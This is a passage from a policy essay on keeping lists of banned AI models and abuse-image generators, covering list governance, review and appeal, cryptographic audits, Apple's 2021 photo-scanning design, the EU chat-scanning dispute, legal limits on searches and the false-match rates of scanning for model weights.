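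China had recently blocked Hugging Face, which might have hoped to regain access. 404 Media did not show that Beijing had asked for the removals, and Hugging Face may have received complaints about only one set of models. But people could question the removals because anyone could compare the models' names. The inconsistency would have been much harder to find if Hugging Face had been working through a secret list of hashes.

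### Limits on what the keeper can list

The law should state what kinds of model the list's keeper may include, and only legislators should be able to add a new kind. Section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act, the British offence covering abuse-image generators, goes further by leaving courts to decide whether a particular model is illegal. A hash list would help hubs find such generators, but a wrong entry wouldn't make anyone guilty. If possessing any listed model were a crime, the keeper would decide the most important part of the case, which is whether the model is illegal.

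A published category of banned models restrains the list's keeper only if it is precisely worded. The "precursor" traits in Sanders and Casar's bill include deceiving humans, which most chatbots can do if someone asks them to play a liar. An official who wanted to ban a particular chatbot could probably find grounds in that wording. A category such as "gives a person without training substantial help in making a listed pathogen" would give the official less discretion, though experts would still argue about what counts as "substantial".

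Officials should also publish the name and file hashes of each general-purpose model on the list, with a summary of the reasons for listing it, but only after the hubs have removed the model. People need to know which models are banned to obey the ban, and journalists could ask why one country's model was on the list when another's was not.

Entries for abuse-image generators should not be public, because some of these models are named after victims. BSR suggested that Lantern, a programme through which companies share warnings about child abusers, make some details public and show more to selected outsiders. Officials could similarly publish the number of generators on the list and let independent reviewers examine the entries.

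### Review, appeal and expiry

NCMEC's repeated reviews suggest that at least two laboratories should test a model before officials list it. They should work separately, since two teams using the same flawed test will make the same mistake. Apple took a similar approach in 2021, when it planned to search for abuse images using only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. The choice of countries would matter a great deal for models, because Britain and the United States might both want to list a Chinese model, while the United States and China might agree on little beyond the most dangerous cases.

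Review takes time, however. If copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 doubled every 35 hours, one copy would become more than 20,000 during a three-week review. Officials could list a model provisionally after one laboratory's test. The entry would lapse after a month unless a second laboratory agreed. During that month, hubs would have to stop downloads, but nobody should face prosecution for keeping a copy.

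The history of the UN sanctions list shows why appeals matter. Governments could add people to it using evidence those people never saw. In 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who was on the list, because he had been given no real chance to defend himself. The next year the UN created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the Security Council.

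An appeal body for models could have similar power. Developers, hubs and people who rely on a derived model should all be able to appeal, since a foreign developer might not bother. If evidence were secret, the body would need experts with security clearance to argue the developer's side. Appeals over lineage would be simpler, because each side's expert could repeat the weight comparison.

Entries based on a model's abilities should also expire, perhaps after two years, unless officials retest the model. A model might be dangerous because it can exploit software flaws that companies later fix. Expiry would make officials justify keeping the ban, though a dangerous model could return to the hubs if the testers fell behind. Entries for abuse-image generators shouldn't expire, because the harm to victims doesn't fade.

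Officials would need a copy of a banned model to retest it. GIFCT's members sometimes remove a hash because they no longer have the original file and can't recheck it. To avoid this problem, officials would have to store every banned model securely for as long as it stayed on the list, and their archive would be an obvious target for thieves.

### Audits and cryptographic proof

Auditors can estimate how many entries are wrong by checking a random sample. If they check 300 entries and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all entries are wrong. On a list of 408,000 items, the size of GIFCT's, that would still allow up to about 4,000 mistakes. A sample of 300 would also have only a 0.07 per cent chance of including a single politically motivated entry.

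A list of dangerous general-purpose models would be much shorter, so auditors could check all of it. They should be able to rerun the tests, and should also examine models that officials tested and decided not to list. If they checked only the listed models, they could miss an equally dangerous one that officials had left off to favour the company that made it.

A dishonest keeper could show auditors one list and send a hub another. Publishing a single hash of the whole list can prevent this. The keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, called the root, remains. The root changes if anyone adds, removes or alters an entry. The keeper publishes it, and every hub checks that its own copy of the list produces the same root. For a list of a million entries, the keeper can prove that the list includes a particular entry by supplying about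 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, without revealing the other entries.

In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University described further proofs for secret lists. The keeper of a list could prove, without revealing its entries, that outside organisations had approved the whole list or that a particular lawful file was not on it. These methods would suit the confidential list of abuse-image generators. The list of general-purpose models would be public, so hubs could simply compare their copies with it.

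None of these proofs shows that an entry is correct. If the approving organisations all accepted the same bad test, every hub would receive the same incorrect entry.

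## What would scanning devices and cloud storage cost in privacy?

Comparing files on a public hub with a list of banned models intrudes little on privacy, because uploaders have already published those files. Scanning private storage or personal devices would be more intrusive, because they also hold photographs, letters and medical records.

| Level | Whose files | What the scanner reads | What prompts the check |
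|---|---|---|---|
| Public uploads | People who publish files | Files that anyone can download | Publication |
| Private cloud storage | Every customer | Whatever the customer hasn't encrypted | An upload |
| On the device | Everyone with the device or app | Files before encryption, perhaps including ones the owner never sends | Sending a file, or just keeping it |
| Inspection on suspicion | One person | That person's devices | Evidence about that person |

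Mistakes in scanning private storage can do serious harm. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor. His phone copied the pictures to Google's cloud, where software flagged them as abuse. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, so he lost his email, phone number and family photographs. The software was meant to detect new abuse images, and matching against a list of known files makes fewer mistakes of this kind.

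### Apple's plan for scanning photographs

Client-side scanning means checking files on the user's own device before they are encrypted or uploaded. Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021. It would have checked photographs that American customers were uploading from their iPhones to iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

The phone first computed a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, for each photograph. A neural network trained to give nearly the same output for resized or recompressed copies turned the photograph into a list of numbers. The software then reduced the list to a 96-bit code, and two photographs matched only if their codes were identical.

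Each phone also carried a table of known abuse-image hashes. Apple had "blinded" the hashes so that the phone's owner couldn't read them, by combining each with a secret number that stayed on Apple's servers. The phone used the photograph's NeuralHash to pick one entry from the table and made an encryption key from that entry. It used the key to encrypt a small package of data, called a safety voucher, and uploaded the voucher with the photograph. Apple's servers could work out the key only if the photograph matched the entry, and the result was not available to the phone.

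One match wasn't enough to let Apple see anything. Inside each voucher, a second lock protected a small copy of the photograph, and all of an account's vouchers used the same second key, s. The phone hid s in a formula with random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

Each voucher contained one point on this curve. Thirty points are enough to calculate the whole curve and therefore s, while 29 reveal nothing about s. Phones also sent occasional fake matches so that Apple couldn't count an account's real matches below the threshold. Once an account passed about 30 matches, Apple could open small copies of the matching photographs. A second perceptual hash would check them, and then an employee would look at them before Apple closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

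The threshold of 30 matches was meant to protect innocent people. Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million ordinary photographs, but assumed a higher rate, one in a million, to be safe. At that rate, somebody with 20,000 photographs has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one false match, so a system that acted on single matches would wrongly flag about two million of every 100 million such customers. Thirty false matches in one account would be practically impossible if the matches were independent, but they may not be, because people often take many nearly identical pictures in a row. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

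### Why Apple dropped it

Most critics accepted that the cryptography worked. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon its plan to scan photographs bound for iCloud, mainly because the same software could search for anything if someone changed the list of what to look for. Apple replied that it would refuse any government that asked for such a change. A software update could also remove the restriction to photographs bound for iCloud.

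NeuralHash was easy to fool. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted an early version from existing iPhones and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the final version would be different and that the second hash check would catch such pictures. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, two of the Princeton researchers who later worked on proofs for secret lists, had built a similar system. They wrote in the *Washington Post* that the technology was dangerous because nothing in the design limited it to child abuse images.

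Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also began offering end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including photographs, so that only the customer's devices can decrypt that data. In 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy, explained the decision to a child-safety group that wanted the plan back. He wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

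Whether a company can keep a promise to refuse government demands depends heavily on the law. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its new encryption to customers in Britain after reports that the British government had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted data.

### Can client-side scanning be safe?

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security researchers, including the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, make the general case against client-side scanning, which checks files on the user's own device. They argue that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Police normally need a reason to search a particular person, but a scanner on every phone searches everyone all the time. It could also reach everything stored on the device, whereas cloud scanning reaches only what people upload to a company.

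They also object on security grounds. The scanner needs access to private files, so anyone who takes control of it gets that access too. Users would have to trust the organisations that supply the list, the company that installs the scanner and every government with power over either. Offenders would also have a copy of the scanner to study. The researchers conclude that the method endangers everybody's security while giving police only doubtful help.

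In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson replied that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be done safely in many situations. Both held senior technical posts in British intelligence, Levy at the National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at GCHQ, but they were writing for themselves. They argued that flaws in one design do not prove that every design must fail. For instance, a system could require several independent child-protection groups to approve each entry on the list of material to scan for, so that no single government could add one. They also argued that different types of online child abuse need different tools. To protect a child from grooming, software on the phone might warn the child without telling anyone else.

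Levy and Robinson are right that doing nothing also does harm, because a company can't report abuse images it can't see. But their safeguards work only while the organisations behind the list stay independent and the law doesn't interfere with them. The main worry in *Bugs in Our Pockets* is what happens after the scanner is on a billion devices. Levy and Robinson's reply is also harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, because no set of independent groups agrees on which ones to ban.

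### The dispute in the European Union

EU law normally forbids messaging and email companies from scanning private messages. A temporary exemption let them search voluntarily for child abuse material, but it expired on 3 April 2026. Two days earlier, IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that the lapse would affect child protection from the first day.

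The European Parliament had repeatedly rejected scanning chats without suspicion. On 9 July its president, Roberta Metsola, nevertheless used an unusual procedure to get a renewed exemption for such scanning through Parliament (Rudl, *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch*, 2026). National governments adopted it later that month. The exemption lasts until 3 April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

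EU-related reports fell by about 58 per cent during the previous lapse, which is still the best evidence of what a lapse does. They fell largely because Facebook, by far the biggest source of reports, chose to switch off its scanning in the EU in December 2020, while Google, Microsoft and several others kept scanning. The effect on children's safety may have been smaller than the fall in reports, because most reports never lead to an arrest.

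The permanent law is still under negotiation. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal would have covered encrypted messages by scanning them on the device. Both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected that part, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). They also largely agree on public content. The planned EU child-protection centre could search public cloud folders and social media for both known and new abuse images (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

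The Council and the Parliament disagree about private, unencrypted messages. The Council wants companies to remain free to scan all their users, but opposes forcing them to scan anyone. The Parliament would force companies to scan, but only for known abuse material, for particular targets and with a judge's approval. The Council fears that companies would find less abuse material if they could scan only suspects. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming as well as known files, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, says that a law permitting mass surveillance would not survive in court.

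By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law, but that agreement now looks less secure. A proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association says the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could let companies scan messages on users' devices (Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

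National ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Council's position, and the negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considered it far from certain that they would. If they fail, the temporary exemption continues until 2028. The Internet Watch Foundation urged the Irish government to reach agreement without delay (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

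By 1 December, 594 scientists and security experts had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026). A day later there were 629 signatories from 34 countries, according to a press release from FPÖ (2026), an Austrian party that opposes the law. The signatories call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and warn that an error rate of a few per cent would expose millions of people's private data. The PhotoDNA tests by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel support the first point, though false matches in those tests were far rarer than a few per cent. Error rates that high are more plausible for software that looks for new images or grooming. The signatories would accept the analysis of private messages if a judicial authority had first identified the suspect.

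None of these rules would permit a search for AI models. The exemption covers only child sexual abuse, so a company that wanted to scan private messages for banned weights would need a new exemption.

### Inspection on suspicion at the British border

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a narrower kind of search. It lets border officers demand that a traveller unlock a device if the officers reasonably suspect it holds child abuse material. Officers could already make travellers hand over a phone or laptop, but not unlock it.

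An officer then runs a program that compares the files on the device with the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files from British police investigations. The scan takes about 15 seconds, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The program looks only for files in the database, so it can't find new abuse images. It copies nothing, and if it finds a match, it alerts the officer without showing the picture.

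A traveller who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits a crime. Officers can then arrest the traveller, seize the device and copy everything on it, and they may find evidence of unrelated offences. A traveller who refuses in order to protect a client's or a source's secrets could therefore lose far more privacy than one who agrees.

In trials that relied on consent, about a fifth of the people asked refused. Officers examined 44 devices, and the Home Office reports that 70 per cent, or about 31, yielded "actionable intelligence". A third of that intelligence, from perhaps ten devices, was relevant to child protection. The Home Office doesn't explain in its factsheet how officers chose the travellers, what counted as actionable or how many devices held a known abuse file. The figures therefore don't give an error rate for the scan, and they are a poor guide to what officers would find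 on randomly chosen phones.

Border searches are well suited to catching people who travel to abuse children. They would do less against banned weights, since travelers can usually download a model after they arrive. Searching for weights would also take much longer. At 150 megabytes a second, a portable hard disk can read about 2 gigabytes in 15 seconds, enough to check several adapters, but reading all of Kimi K3 would take almost three hours.

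### When does a company's search become the state's?

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the American government but not searches that a private company makes for its own reasons, which is why American law doesn't require companies to look for abuse images. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed officers to repeat a delivery company's search, as long as they went no further than the company had.

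A company can become an agent of the government even if no law compels it to act. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to test workers for drugs after certain incidents. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and claimed a share of the results. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable for railway safety. If Congress encouraged cloud companies to search for banned models and send officials the results, without requiring it, courts might therefore apply the Fourth Amendment to those searches too.

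Scanning public hubs raises few privacy problems. Somebody who offers a model publicly can hardly expect it to stay private, so Congress could probably order hubs to check public uploads. But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with a provider, and the same reasoning would probably protect a private cloud folder.

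The government's best argument would come from cases about drug-sniffing dogs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that having a dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband that nobody has a right to possess. An exact hash match against a list of contraband is similar because it reveals only whether a listed file is present.

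This argument has two weaknesses. A federal district court in Pennsylvania rejected a similar one in *United States v. Crist* (2008), holding that investigators searched a computer when they hashed every file on its hard drive. The comparison to a drug-sniffing dog also works only if nobody may lawfully have the file. If a ban exempted safety researchers or security firms, a match would sometimes reveal lawful possession, whereas an alert from a dog trained to find cocaine rarely does. The comparison would be weaker still if the fingerprint also matched lawful models related to the banned one.

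European courts instead ask whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that a duty to decrypt messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for every user. That reasoning could also count against scanners on everyone's devices.

### What a scanner would have to read to find weights

Exact hashing is the least intrusive way to look for banned weights in private storage. Many cloud services already hash customers' files to detect errors or avoid storing duplicates, so comparing those hashes with a short list of hashes of banned weights would give the company little new information. But exact hashing would miss a model that the customer had fine-tuned or quantized.

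A weight fingerprint could identify many of those copies, but the company's software would have to open each model and read its weights. The software can then discard the weights and keep only the fingerprint. But if the fingerprint of a start-up's lawful private model leaked, for example, competitors might learn which base model the start-up had secretly used. Some customers' models are themselves confidential, such as a hospital's model trained on patient records.

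If a customer encrypts a model before uploading it, only a scanner on the customer's own computer could read the weights, either before encryption or when the customer decrypts them to run the model. A government that wanted to search encrypted archives without already suspecting their owners would therefore probably turn to client-side scanning.

Such a scanner could be more open than Apple's in one respect. Apple had to blind its list because abuse-image hashes are confidential. If officials published the hashes and fingerprints of banned general-purpose models, owners could check which models the scanner was set to detect. The list would also be small. A fingerprint from SELF, a method for tracing altered models, takes up about 16 kilobytes if each of its 4,096 numbers takes 4 bytes, so fingerprints for a thousand banned models would take up about 16 megabytes.

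Apple's most important protection for innocent people, ignoring the first 29 matches, would not work for model weights. It suits abuse images because many collectors have far more than 30 known pictures. A person needs only one copy of a banned model, so waiting for 30 different matches would miss nearly everyone. Counting 30 matching parts of one file would not help, because a mistake about the first part could easily recur in the rest.

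Installing the scanner would also be harder. Apple controls the software on every iPhone, but the computers that can run large models are mostly desktops and servers. Many of these use Linux, a free operating system that anyone may modify, so no company could add a scanner to all of them. Legislators would have to ban running a computer without approved software, which would affect every programmer and research laboratory in the country, including the great majority with no interest in the banned model.

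### How many innocent people would a scan flag?

The answer depends heavily on how rare banned models are. Suppose that cloud companies hold 500 million personal accounts and that one in 50 contains an AI model of some kind. That makes 10 million accounts. Suppose also that 5,000 of these contain a banned model. If q is the share of model-holding accounts with a banned model, s the share of those that the scanner catches and f the share of innocent model-holders that it wrongly flags, then

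P(banned model | match) = sq / [sq + f(1 − q)]

The table assumes that q is 0.0005, that exact hashes catch 40 per cent of the banned models, and that fingerprints catch 90 per cent. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Method | Wrongly flags | Guilty accounts found | Innocent accounts flagged | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Practically none | 2,000 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
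| Fingerprint | 1 in 100 | 4,500 | About 100,000 | 4% |
| Fingerprint | 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | About 10,000 | 31% |
| Fingerprint | 1 in a million | 4,500 | About 10 | 99.8% |

A fingerprint that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of innocent people would still flag 22 of them for every guilty person. Published tests of most fingerprints are too small to rule out an error rate that high. Investigators could check each match with a slower, more reliable test, but that would mean examining the private files of 100,000 innocent people.

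The figures get worse if the banned model is related to popular lawful ones. Suppose somebody made it by fine-tuning a lawful base model, and one in 20 of the 10 million accounts contains that base model or a harmless version of it. The fingerprint would match the models in those 500,000 accounts, and fewer than 1 per cent of all matches would be banned models. A more accurate fingerprint wouldn't help, because the matched models would in fact be related to the banned one.

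These counts exclude the other 490 million accounts. Nobody would accuse their owners of anything, but the software would still have to search their files to check that they contain no banned model.

Scanning only people already under suspicion would raise the share of correct matches more than a better scanner would. Suppose investigators have evidence about 1,000 people, a third of whom hold the banned model. Using the fingerprint that wrongly flags 1 in 100, they would find about 300 of the 333 holders and wrongly flag about seven of the 667 others. About 98 per cent of the matches would be right, compared with 4 per cent when everyone is scanned with the same fingerprint. But the investigators would miss any holder they had no reason to suspect, which could be most of the 5,000 holders.
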